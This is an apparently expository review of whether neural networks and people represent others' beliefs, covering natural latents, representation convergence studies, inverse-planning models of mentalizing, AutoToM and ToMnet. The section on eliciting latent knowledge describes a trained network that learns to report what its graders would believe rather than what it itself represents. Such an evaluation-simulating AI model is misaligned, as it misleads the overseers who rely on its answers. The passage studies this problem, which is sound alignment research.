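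Neither figure is an estimate about belief, which resembles both categories in some ways. Like values, beliefs are properties of people rather than objects, and in 2020 Wentworth said his largest source of doubt was how to think about the properties of natural abstractions. But beliefs are also among the things people care about. Someone who doesn't want to mislead Sally cares about what Sally thinks, but can't observe it directly and has to represent it in their own model of the world. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the inputs to human values in general as latent variables in people's models of the world.

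Several objections in the 2021 discussion also apply to belief. One reader argues that a concept is likely to be natural only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes, rather than on the history of the people who use it. "Tree" seems more likely to meet this condition than "justice", which may reflect human social instincts. Another reader points to traditional Polynesian navigators, who steer between two islands by tracking the apparent position of a third, which may be imaginary. Some anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had great trouble with Western maps. If concepts depend this much on the task and the tools, the concept of belief that people need for conversation might be of little use in a network that predicts purchases.

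Wentworth replies that what someone needs affects which natural abstractions she uses, but not which ones are available. For example, people who have never encountered snow have no concept of it. He expects the available concepts to be roughly discrete, so that no natural abstraction is only slightly different from "tree". He compares this to sorting points on a graph into clusters. Different methods may find six clusters or two, and may draw the boundaries slightly differently, but they don't find a continuous range of options between six and two. Belief is a hard case for this view, because the concept "where Sally thinks the marble is" is close to "where Sally last saw the marble".

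The discussion also suggests that a network could learn about belief because people use the concept. If influential people use a concept, it becomes useful for predicting events far away, even if it would not otherwise be natural. People explain, accuse and excuse in terms of belief, and a judge may give a longer sentence to someone who knew the gun was loaded. A language model has to predict this talk, so it would need the concept even if something else predicted human movements better. Finding the concept of belief in a language model is therefore weaker evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than finding it in a network trained only on how people move.

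### When one predictor's variable must be a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when two agents' concepts have to correspond. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. They give the same probabilities to the possible values of two observations, X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. Each model also has its own latent variables, which explain everything the two observations have in common. In other words, once Alice knows the value of her latent Λ, observing X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂:

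P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. A second condition, redundancy, requires that either observation alone be enough to work out the latent:

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Here H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after observing X. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. By the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of whichever mediating latent Bob uses, so its value could in principle be calculated from the value of Bob's.

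Temperature shows why. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container, and Alice's latent is that temperature. She can estimate it very precisely from either region. Once she knows it, she can learn almost nothing about how the molecules in one region are moving from how those in the other are moving.

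Bob uses some other set of variables that also makes the two regions independent. Suppose he couldn't tell from his variables whether the gas was at 20 or 30 degrees. Examining the first region would tell him, and he would learn something new about the second region, which must be at the same temperature. But then the regions would not be independent given his variables, so his variables must already determine the temperature.

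This argument requires Bob's variables to mediate and Alice's to be redundant. If Alice's latent also mediates, it is the smallest variable that does, because every other mediating variable must contain all the information in it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest, as an intuition rather than as part of the theorem, that a system with limited room to pass information between its parts will often learn natural latents.

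They also prove that only natural latents have the guarantee. Bob could choose the complete state of the first region as his latent. It mediates trivially, since someone who already knows that state learns nothing more by looking at the region. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, the first region alone must determine hers. Bob could equally have chosen the second region, so that region alone must determine hers too.

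The conditions need not hold exactly. If Bob's latent misses mediation by at most ε_med bits, and each observation leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again with the same coin. The coin's bias is unknown, and all biases are equally likely at the start. Each batch nearly always reveals which side won in the other, leaving only 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The batches are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won.

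### Is Sally's belief a natural latent?

The following example uses invented numbers to apply Wentworth and Lorell's theorem to beliefs, which they do not do themselves. The latent is where Sally thinks the marble is, either the basket or the box. The two are equally likely at the start, so the latent has 1 bit of uncertainty. X₁ is where she reaches, and X₂ is where she says the marble is.

Suppose each act matches her belief 95% of the time, and that her slips of the hand have nothing to do with her slips of the tongue. Her belief then mediates exactly. Redundancy holds only roughly, because after seeing one act an observer is still uncertain by

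0.05 log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits

The theorem then guarantees that any other mediating latent leaves at most 2 × 0.29, or about 0.57 bits, of uncertainty about her belief. This rules out a predictor whose variables have nothing to do with what Sally believes, but not much more. Suppose Sally's beliefs about the marble are false 1% of the time. A predictor whose only variable was the marble's location would leave an average of 0.08 bits of uncertainty about her belief, which is well within the limit, yet it would fail every false-belief test.

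If Sally lies half the time regardless of what she believes, her words carry no information about the marble, and someone who hears them still has the full 1 bit of uncertainty. The limit rises to 0.29 + 1 = 1.29 bits, more than the original 1 bit of uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The two acts are then statistically independent, and a predictor can forecast both as well as possible without any latent variable by giving each place a probability of one half.

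Unknown goals cause a different problem. Suppose that half the time Sally wants the marble, so she reaches for and names the place where she thinks it is. The other half of the time she wants to mislead Ann, so she reaches for and names the other place. For simplicity, assume she never makes a mistake. Someone who knows Sally thinks the marble is in the basket still can't tell which place she will name, but can be sure after seeing where she reaches. The two acts are therefore not independent given her belief, so mediation fails. Redundancy fails too, because neither act reveals her belief.

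The place Sally is currently favoring is a natural latent of these two acts, because either act reveals it and it explains everything they have in common. A predictor that learned it would forecast both acts perfectly without representing what Sally believes. Combining her belief and her goal into one variable restores mediation, because together they determine both acts. It does not restore redundancy, because one act does not reveal both her belief and her goal. If Sally reaches for the box, she either thinks the marble is there and wants it, or thinks it is in the basket and is misleading Ann.

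Observing more kinds of action helps. Suppose Sally also glances at the place where she thinks the marble is whenever she thinks nobody is looking, whatever her goal. Let X₁ be a glance and a reach, and X₂ be another glance and a statement. In each pair, the glance reveals her belief, and whether the other action agrees with the glance reveals her goal. The joint belief-and-goal variable is therefore a natural latent. Her belief alone fails mediation, because both pairs also reflect her goal, but it satisfies redundancy, so any latent that satisfies mediation must determine it. This is a reason to expect a predictor to infer beliefs and goals together, like the models that psychologists compare with human judgements.

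Pooling many acts also reduces the effect of slips. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this for a die of unknown bias, where treating 1,000 rolls as two groups of 500 gives a much better guarantee than treating them as 1,000 separate observations. In the case where Sally simply wants the marble and each act independently matches her belief 95% of the time, an observer's remaining uncertainty about her belief falls from 0.29 bits after one act to about 0.04 after three and about 0.007 after five. With five acts in each group, any other mediating latent can leave at most about 0.014 bits of uncertainty about her belief. This bound excludes the predictor that tracks only the marble's location. Pooling does not help with statements that are true half the time at random, or with acts that all depend on the same unknown goal in the same way.

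Sally may not perform ten acts from one false belief, because she changes her mind when she reaches into the basket and finds it empty. A gas, by contrast, keeps its temperature for as long as anyone needs to measure it. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents wherever some part of a system stays fixed while the rest gets scrambled, so a lasting belief is a better candidate for a natural latent than a brief one. If Sally has thought for years that her brother stole a watch, the belief will have shaped hundreds of conversations and invitations. The theorem gives the least support to short-lived beliefs, which are the kind psychologists test most. Many false-belief tests concern beliefs that last only a few minutes.

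### What being a function of other variables leaves out

Even a perfect natural latent need not appear as a separate variable in another predictor. The theorem allows Bob's latent to be anything that mediates, including a full record of the first observation. So a predictor that stores everything Sally does can satisfy both this theorem and the one about predictive states. Her belief would be a function of that record, but the predictor would not have to calculate it.

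*Alignment By Default* made a similar point about values five years before the theorem. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict anything they did, so it would contain all the information about their values. Finding those values would still require working out which arrangements of molecules corresponded to them. Wentworth expects values to be easier to find in real systems, which can't pass around that much information and so need summaries.

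The function that recovers the belief might also be very complicated, so a probe could fail to find Sally's belief even in a network that determines it exactly. The theorem also does not require a network to use the belief in making its predictions, which is the sixth criterion for a belief-like variable. Of the six criteria, the theorem comes closest to guaranteeing the second, that the variable follows what the agent could learn.

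The assumption that both agents make the same predictions can also fail. Suppose a second predictor can tell from a scan of Sally's brain exactly how she will move her hand and which words she will say. Before the scan, both predictors might give each place a 50% chance. Afterwards, only the second is certain, so their predictions differ and the theorem does not apply. The second predictor also has nothing left for a belief variable to explain. One could restore the agreement by treating the scan as one of its latent variables and averaging over all the scans it might have received. But the theorem would then show only that the scan contains enough information to work out what Sally thinks, which is not very surprising.

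### Evidence that networks converge

Whether trained networks learn the same concepts is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues (2024), who proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues claim that as networks improve, their internal representations grow more alike and approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people, with the argument that if brains share this representation too, better language models should resemble brain activity more closely.

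Researchers test such claims by giving two networks matching inputs, such as a picture and its description, and comparing the resulting activations. One measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among all the inputs. Another counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbors are the same in both networks.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. CKA gives positive scores even to unrelated networks, and these scores rise as the number of activations grows relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances to score high by luck. The first problem affects the neighbor measure much less. With 1,024 inputs and ten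 neighbors, unrelated networks would share about 1% of their neighbors, however many activations they had.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times, so that a picture might go with another picture's description, and recalculated the score each time, including the search for the best layers. They counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded what shuffled pairs typically produced. They then repeated the 2024 comparison with 204 pairs of language and vision models. Before the correction, CKA scores rose with the language models' ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for the neighbor measure stayed near 0.85. As networks become more capable, their representations increasingly match in which inputs are close to one another, but not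 in how far apart the inputs are. Comparisons between video and language models gave a similar pattern.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this. It reports that agreement about relations among inputs extends beyond near neighbors to the overall structure, even after correction, and generally strengthens in larger models. It also finds that agreement weakens substantially as the measure requires a closer match in distances. Both papers therefore support some convergence, but not the idea that networks learn identical representations.

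Other critics doubt that the agreement shows shared understanding. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models were most similar in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA score of 0.864 compared with 0.612. The paper attributes the similarity that survives training to shared architecture and data. It compares this to the early visual system, which is similar across mammals even though their systems for planning and deciding differ greatly. If that is right, evidence of convergence may be least relevant to belief, since working out what Sally thinks takes more than recognizing the objects in the story.

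*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the worry that a high similarity score may reflect a spurious correlation rather than representations of the same thing. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may have to take into account what the representations do in a task. This resembles the requirement that a predictor use its belief variable. Predicting how actions change the world is closer to folk psychology than matching pictures with text, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in this kind of prediction as largely unexplored.

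The comparisons by Gröger and colleagues used images, videos and accompanying text, and did not single out concepts of mental states. An overall score would be a poor measure of agreement about belief, because two networks could agree about thousands of ordinary scenes and disagree about the few in which someone is mistaken. A more direct test would give many networks the four versions of the Sally story. The version in which Ann moves the marble unseen has the marble in the same place as one other version, but Sally looks in the same place as in others. If unrelated networks all represented it as more similar to the versions in which Sally looks in the basket, they would at least be converging on something that tracks her behavior. Even then, networks trained on similar text might agree because people write about belief in similar ways.

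### Getting a network to report the belief

Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true of belief, and a network has a variable for what Sally thinks, people would still want the network to report that variable's value. In 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the general problem of training an AI system to report the information it has about things its developers cannot check.

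Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that rewarding a system for answers its developers judge to be true cannot guarantee that it answers honestly. The paper defines an honest answer as the one the system itself considers most probable, and a truthful answer as a correct one. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman is honest but not truthful. Developers can't reward honesty directly because they can't see what the system considers probable.

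In the Sally example, graders watch a video of the room during training and ask the network where Sally thinks the marble is. They always judge correctly whether she saw Ann move it. An honest network gets every answer right, but so does what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, a network that reports what the graders would conclude. The graders therefore reward both networks equally.

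In a case that arises after training, Ann phones Sally and tells her about the move. The network has access to the call, but the graders' video does not include it. An honest network answers "the box", while the evaluation simulator answers "the basket". The simulator may well have a variable for Sally's belief and use it correctly to predict where she will reach, but it answers the question using what the *graders* would believe. It could therefore represent both Sally's belief and the graders' belief, and report the wrong one.

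Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers any training method that relies on the graders' feedback and has no preference among systems that perform perfectly in training. If the graders make a mistake in even one kind of situation outside training, such a method may produce the evaluation simulator, though the theorem does not give the probability of this outcome. If the graders make mistakes during training that a system could learn to predict, every system that is fully capable at earning the reward is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful because a system can't learn to imitate them and may still do best by being honest.

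In 2020, Wentworth had hoped to exploit a similar difference. He suggested that if a network already had a simple embedding of human values, developers could train a second system on rough data about what people want. The data would have to be good enough to point to the embedding, but too noisy for the system to learn how people had produced the data. He warned that there might be no such level of noise, and gave the plan a 10–20% chance of working even if the embedding existed.

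The impossibility result assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this to be roughly true, so the problem would remain even if the hypothesis were entirely correct about belief. But the proof applies only to training methods that evaluate a system by its behavior and don't otherwise favor honest systems. It does not rule out methods that examine activations to determine what the system represents.

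## Bayesian inverse planning compared with human judgements

People also predict human behavior, and they seem the most likely of all predictors to use beliefs. Psychologists test this by building a mathematical model of an observer who attributes beliefs and goals, then comparing its output with real observers' judgements. The usual method is inverse planning, which infers an agent's beliefs and goals by finding which ones would have made the observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare it to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision has to work back from the image to the scene. Likewise, planning turns beliefs and goals into actions, and an observer has to work back from the actions to the beliefs and goals.

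### From beliefs and goals to actions, and back

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, describe the agent in three steps. She sees whatever is in her line of sight. She combines this with what she already believed, using Bayes' rule, to form a new belief. Then she plans, weighing how much she wants each outcome against the effort of getting it. The observer assumes that she usually picks the best action but sometimes doesn't, following what is known as the softmax rule:

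Pr(a | B, D) = exp(β U(a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β U(a′))

Here U(a) is the benefit minus the effort that an agent with beliefs B and desires D expects from action a. The sum runs over all the actions available to her. If β is 0, she acts at random, and if β is large, she almost always chooses the action she expects to be best.

The observer sees the action A and has to infer the rest. Let B₀ be the agent's initial belief, V what she then sees, B₁ her updated belief, D her desires and S the actual situation. By Bayes' rule,

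Pr(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | V, B₀) × Pr(V | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

The first three factors on the right represent planning, belief updating and seeing. The last represents what the observer thought likely before the agent moved. The observer multiplies the four factors for every combination of beliefs, desires and situations, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

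Suppose Sally wants a marble and is standing next to a basket with a red one in it. A closed box at the far end of the room may contain a blue marble. Her favorite color is worth 4 points and the other color 1 point. She loses 1 point for walking to the box and another for walking back. The observer doesn't know which color she prefers, or whether she thinks the box holds the blue marble or is empty, and gives each of the four combinations a 25% chance. The calculation below sets β to 1.

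| Sally prefers | She thinks the box holds | Value of taking the red marble now | Value of walking to the box | Chance that she walks | Probability after she walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue marble | 4 | 2 | 12% | 10% |
| Red | Nothing | 4 | 2 | 12% | 10% |
| Blue | Blue marble | 1 | 3 | 88% | 71% |
| Blue | Nothing | 1 | −1 | 12% | 10% |

When Sally walks past the basket to the box, the probability that she prefers blue rises from 50% to 81%, and so does the probability that she thinks the blue marble is in the box. If she had taken the red marble straight away, both would have fallen to 36%. If β were 2, meaning that the observer expects fewer slips, both would rise to 97% after she walks past the basket.

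The two inferences also depend on each other. If Sally's brother says she prefers red, the probability that she expected a blue marble drops back to 50%, because going to the box makes equally little sense for someone who prefers red, whatever she thinks is inside. If he says she prefers blue, the probability rises to 88%. The box's actual contents don't affect these inferences, since Sally can't see into it. The observer can therefore attribute to her a belief that the observer knows to be false.

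### The food-truck experiments

Baker and colleagues' 2009 model assumed that agents could see their whole environment and so had only true beliefs, which meant that the experiments could not test how people attribute false ones. Observers watched animated agents move through simple mazes in which a diagonal step had √2 times the cost of a straight one. In one experiment the observers judged the agent's goal while it was moving, in a second they judged afterwards what its goal had been earlier, and in a third they predicted what it would do next. The researchers compared versions of the model in which the agent had one fixed goal, could change its goal, or could have subgoals on the way to a final one. They took the results as evidence that people infer goals in an approximately rational way and are flexible about what kind of goal they attribute.

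*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the approach to beliefs and desires together, and the 2017 study is the fullest test. In its main scenario, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then turns back and buys Korean food. Most people conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, so they attribute to him a false belief and the goal of reaching a truck that isn't there.

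The researchers varied the trucks present, the layout of the buildings, where the student started and the path he took. Sixteen people from a subject pool at MIT watched the resulting animations and rated, on seven-point scales, how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially thought was in the far spot. In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw an agent's paths through a building with three hidden food carts and had to work out where each cart was. They knew that the agent preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A or B might be closed. If the agent looks north, then goes west, then returns north to eat, most people infer that B is in the north and that A is in the west but closed. If the agent had found C in the west, he would have gone on to look for A in the east.

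Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three rivals. The first assumes the agent's beliefs are true. The second allows false beliefs but puts no penalty on walking. The third leaves out mental states and predicts ratings directly from how the agent moves relative to each location, using weights that the researchers fitted to people's answers. The table gives each model's correlation with average human ratings on scenarios not used in the fitting.

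| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Beliefs fixed to the facts | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion rule | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The marble example shows why the first two rivals do badly. Suppose the box is empty. The first rival requires Sally's beliefs to match the facts, so she knows the box is empty, and her walk is equally pointless whichever color she prefers. The observer learns nothing about her preference, so leaving out false beliefs also damages the inference about desires. The second rival treats walking as free, so someone who prefers red loses nothing by walking to the box and back, and the detour raises the probability that Sally prefers blue only to 59%.

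The motion rule is a more serious rival. In the first experiment, it predicted people's belief ratings as well as the full model did without using a belief variable, so those ratings alone could not rule it out. False-belief tests try to exclude this kind of shortcut, such as "he walked towards the far spot, so he thought his truck was there". Baker and colleagues point out that the rule's predictions fell into two clusters, whereas people's ratings were more graded. It was also the worst model of desires. It transferred badly, needing ten weights for the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second, where its correlation was 0.61, with an uncertainty interval from 0.10 to 0.83. The full model used the same account of seeing, updating and planning in both experiments, which is the economy that researchers on animal minds attribute to an intervening variable.

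The result is less impressive than 73 scenarios might suggest, because the scenarios fall into only seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, the model's predictions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings (a correlation of 0.07), so for desires the test amounts to getting seven patterns right. For beliefs, the correlation within types was modest, at 0.28. The researchers also generated 78 scenarios but left out five in which no rational agent would have behaved as the student did. Those five would be the most relevant to Stich's view that we readily understand people who aren't rational.

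Other researchers have since reproduced the central inference with a different method. Given a scene with the Korean truck on the near side of a wall and the Lebanese truck on the far side, the model in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) confidently infers that the student now knows where the Lebanese truck is and likes Mexican food best.

### What people mean when they say that someone believes something

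The food-truck observers rated beliefs on a scale that the researchers had designed, but people usually talk about beliefs in sentences. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) tested whether inverse planning could explain how people judge such sentences. A player in a maze wants one of four gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each door opens only with a key of the same color, and some keys are hidden in boxes. As the player moves, observers judge which gem she is after and rate sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." If she needs a blue key and walks straight past box 1, she presumably doesn't think there is a blue key in it.

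The model first uses a language model to translate each sentence into logic. Inverse planning then assigns probabilities to the player's possible goals and beliefs, and the sentence's rating is the total probability of the beliefs that make it true. One hundred people each judged nine of the 18 mazes. The model's judgements correlated with theirs at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for sentences about belief. A simpler model, which assumed that the player always moves physically closer to her gem, reached only 0.17 for goals and at best 0.19 for beliefs, because that assumption fails when she takes a detour to fetch a key.

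These are very good fits, but they don't bear on false belief. The player knows what is in every box, and the model assumes that she does, so her belief matches the facts in every possibility the model includes. The model would therefore give the same number for "the player believes that there is a red key in box 1" as for "there is a red key in box 1". The neighbour's estimates of where the marble was and of what Sally thought could never differ in this model. Ying and colleagues name the lack of false and uncertain beliefs as a key limitation. Their experiment shows that people use an agent's plans to work out hidden facts, which requires something that combines with goals, but it doesn't show that this something can be wrong.

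The study's participants also seemed to ignore how likely a sentence was before they saw any evidence. "There is a red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more possible arrangements than "There is a red key in box 1", so an ideal Bayesian would start out more confident of it. But the model fitted participants' ratings better (0.92 against 0.86) when it started every sentence at 50% and changed that only as evidence came in. Suppose the player does something three times as likely if a sentence is true as if it is false. The better-fitting model rates the sentence at 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, however many arrangements make it true. An ideal Bayesian who had started at 20% would rate it at 43%. Ying and colleagues suggest that people are willing to say someone believes a thing only when they have evidence of the belief. If so, a person's rating of what Sally thinks might not be the probability that person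 would use to bet on where Sally will go.

### Agents who plan badly

The softmax rule treats mistakes as random slips that are rarer the worse their consequences, but many human mistakes aren't like that. A player who thinks only two moves ahead may use her one red key on the nearest door and then find that she needed it for another. An observer who expects good planning with occasional slips may find this so unlikely that a bizarre goal seems a better explanation. Stich's boy at the lemonade stand raises the same problem. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) brings agents with limited planning ability into the Bayesian framework. This solves the problem in principle, because the planner that the observer inverts doesn't have to be good, but it also gives the observer more ways to explain any given action.

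*Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) describes scenes with a robot and several doors in which full inverse planning picks a different goal than people do. A version with a bias about the predictability of the robot's plan matched people better. Only the full model became less accurate as the task grew more complex. People may therefore be using a method that requires less computation than full inverse planning but agrees with it in small, simple mazes.

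*Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) examines when a simpler model is good enough. The food-truck results suggest that one such case is when everyone can see everything, because fixing an agent's beliefs to the facts then gives the right predictions with much less calculation. If Sally's box were made of glass, for example, an observer would lose nothing by ignoring what she thinks is in it. A sensible observer with limited time might track beliefs only when somebody's view is blocked.

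### A program that chooses which mental variables to use

In all of these models, researchers decided beforehand to include belief as a variable. Newer systems use language models for some steps. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) adapts the food-truck task to restaurants that may be open or closed, and uses a language model to propose what the agent might want and believe and how likely each action would be given those desires and beliefs. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) go further by letting the program choose which mental variables to include for each question.

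AutoToM reads a story and a question about it. A language model proposes the smallest set of variables that might answer the question, suggests a few possible values for each, and estimates the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. The program then scores the result:

U = −H − α|M|

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, |M| is the number of hidden mental variables, and α, set at 0.02, is the penalty for each variable. If the score is too low, the program tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or a belief about someone else's mind, and keeps the addition that raises the score most. If no addition raises it enough, the program includes an earlier moment of the story and tries again.

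In one story, a florist called Kavya sees that her roses are fresh. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM starts with two hidden variables, what Kavya observes and what she believes. These don't determine whether she noticed the damage, so it gives each answer a probability of 50%. The uncertainty is 0.693 (measured with natural logarithms) and the penalty for using two variables is 0.04, which gives a score of −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Someone with that goal would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so the probability that she thinks they are fresh rises to 97% and the score rises to −0.195.

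Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM, with GPT-4o as its language model, on five sets of questions about stories and videos. It answered 81% correctly on average, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone and 83% for a version of AutoToM whose variables the researchers chose by hand. The advantage over GPT-4o was largest on questions about nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another character thinks. With four levels of nesting, AutoToM scored 55% and GPT-4o 25%. Much stronger language models have appeared since early 2025, so the gap is now mainly useful for comparing methods. AutoToM's extra steps could also reduce accuracy. On one set's questions about where an object really was, which need no mental variables, AutoToM scored 93% and GPT-4o 100%.

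Whether the program includes belief depends on the question. At each moment it can choose among 30 combinations of variables. Six of them leave out belief, so the agent responds to the actual state of the world. Others keep belief and leave out goals. For ToMi, a set of stories much like Sally's, the suitable model tracks what each character observes and therefore believes, but ignores what they want because the questions don't depend on it.

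The researchers also ran a version that always used observation, belief, goal and action, and its average fell to 72%. Results on the separate tests don't suggest that belief is often unnecessary. Most of the loss seems to come from having the wrong variables alongside belief, or too simple a kind of belief. The fixed version did better than AutoToM on a set about people searching a flat for objects (80% against 76%) and about as well on Kavya's set. On ToMi it scored 76% against 88%, although both versions can use belief there, so irrelevant goals and actions probably caused the drop. The biggest drop, from 81% to 51%, was on MuMA-ToM, where a third of the question types concern what one person believes about another's goal. A model of one person's beliefs about physical objects is too simple for that.

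Two features of AutoToM limit what its choices can reveal. Its scoring rule rewards confidence in an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. With two hidden variables, about 64% confidence is enough for the program to stop. The program also selects variables only from a list that its designers took from earlier models of the mind, so it can leave belief out but can't replace it with an unfamiliar variable, even if that variable would predict Kavya's behavior better.

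### Predicting attributions and predicting behavior

According to *Satisficing Mentalizing*, researchers usually judge these models by their correlation with human ratings of mental states. The food-truck model therefore predicts what observers say about the student, and it would score well even if they were wrong about him. The student has no actual beliefs to compare with their ratings, because he is a triangle moving along a path that the researchers chose. A model can describe perfectly how people attribute beliefs and still be a poor guide to what people do, because it would reproduce any mistakes in those attributions.

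The studies are good evidence that *people* use belief as a variable when they predict behavior. Observers' judgements about desires, beliefs and hidden facts fit together as they would if produced by a false belief combined with a goal, and the models without false beliefs or without effort fit much worse. This evidence concerns what observers compute more than how they compute it. Baker and colleagues suggest that an observer might first infer the student's desires while assuming nothing about his beliefs, and then work out what he must have expected, rather than run through every combination of belief and desire. They also think that neural networks could learn quick approximations to the same inferences, which might have no separate belief variable for a researcher to find or change.

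The evidence is much weaker on whether a *learned* predictor would come to represent belief. The designers of these models built in the belief variable, along with rules for how seeing changes it and how it guides action, so it meets most of the criteria for a belief-like variable by design. Removing it makes the models worse, but this compares a hand-built model only with a reduced version of itself, and the only other kind of model tested was a motion rule with a few weights. A large network trained on the same animations might have matched the ratings in some other way. Networks that learn to predict agents without a built-in belief variable are the more direct test.

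In defense of the approach, Baker and colleagues reasonably argue that moving through space to reach food is an ancient problem that people may well solve efficiently, and that observers have finely tuned expectations about how others will solve it. In such settings, observers' attributions would be accurate as well as rational, and a model of the observer would also be a fair model of the person observed. People have arguably also had strong reasons to become good at predicting one another. If the best predictors of human behavior we know of use belief, that is some reason to expect other good predictors to use it too.

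But Baker and colleagues recognise a limit to this reply. Many experiments in behavioral economics show people failing to maximise their expected benefit. The researchers suggest that these results surprise us because we overestimate how rational people are. If so, a model of the observer would reproduce the overestimate. It could match what people expect others to choose, for example when picking a pension or a lottery ticket, but mispredict what others do choose. Models fitted to large records of human choices can test this directly.

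The third of the 2009 experiments asked observers to make predictions, but it still tested the model against the observers' expectations rather than against what agents actually did. *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier paper by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, comes closer to predicting behavior. It uses an inferred goal to predict how an agent will act in a new situation, or after the constraints on its movement change. One would expect beliefs and goals to be useful predictors in such cases. If someone builds a wall across the room, an observer who has inferred that Sally wants the blue marble and thinks it is in the box can predict her new route at once, whereas a rule about which way she tends to walk would need new data.

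Khalvati et al. (2019) studied people making decisions in groups. Their model accounted for participants' behavior significantly better than descriptive models or model-free reinforcement learning, in which a person repeats whatever was rewarded before without any model of why. This is the right kind of evidence because it tests the models against participants' own choices. But model-free reinforcement learning is a fairly weak baseline, and a network free to learn any pattern in the choices would be a much stronger one.

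## Networks that learn to predict artificial agents

Artificial agents are convenient for testing networks that have no built-in belief variable. The experimenter knows exactly what an agent has seen and what earns it a reward, and can rerun it from the same moment with one thing changed, which is not possible with a person.

In the founding experiment, *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behavior of agents in small grid mazes. ToMnet has three parts that are trained together. The character net turns recordings of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The mental-state net does the same for the current episode so far. The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state of the maze and outputs probabilities for the agent's next move, the object it will end up taking and the squares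 it will visit. The names describe what the designers wanted each part to do. The mental-state net's output has to help with the predictions, but nothing in the training requires it to represent beliefs.

Each maze has 11 × 11 squares, some walls, four objects and a subgoal. An agent earns the most by stepping on the subgoal first and then taking its favorite object. The agents are neural networks too, and learned this by trial and error. Of the three kinds, blind agents receive only their own last move and reward. Sighted agents without memory react to whatever is in a 5 × 5 window around them. Sighted agents with memory have the same window but can also remember what they saw earlier. ToMnet learned from 120 agents and then predicted the behavior of 120 new ones. It received no labels for the agents' kinds, but after a few past episodes it predicted that blind agents would carry on until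 they hit a wall, that sighted agents without memory would take whatever object they came across, and that those with memory would explore and look for the subgoal.

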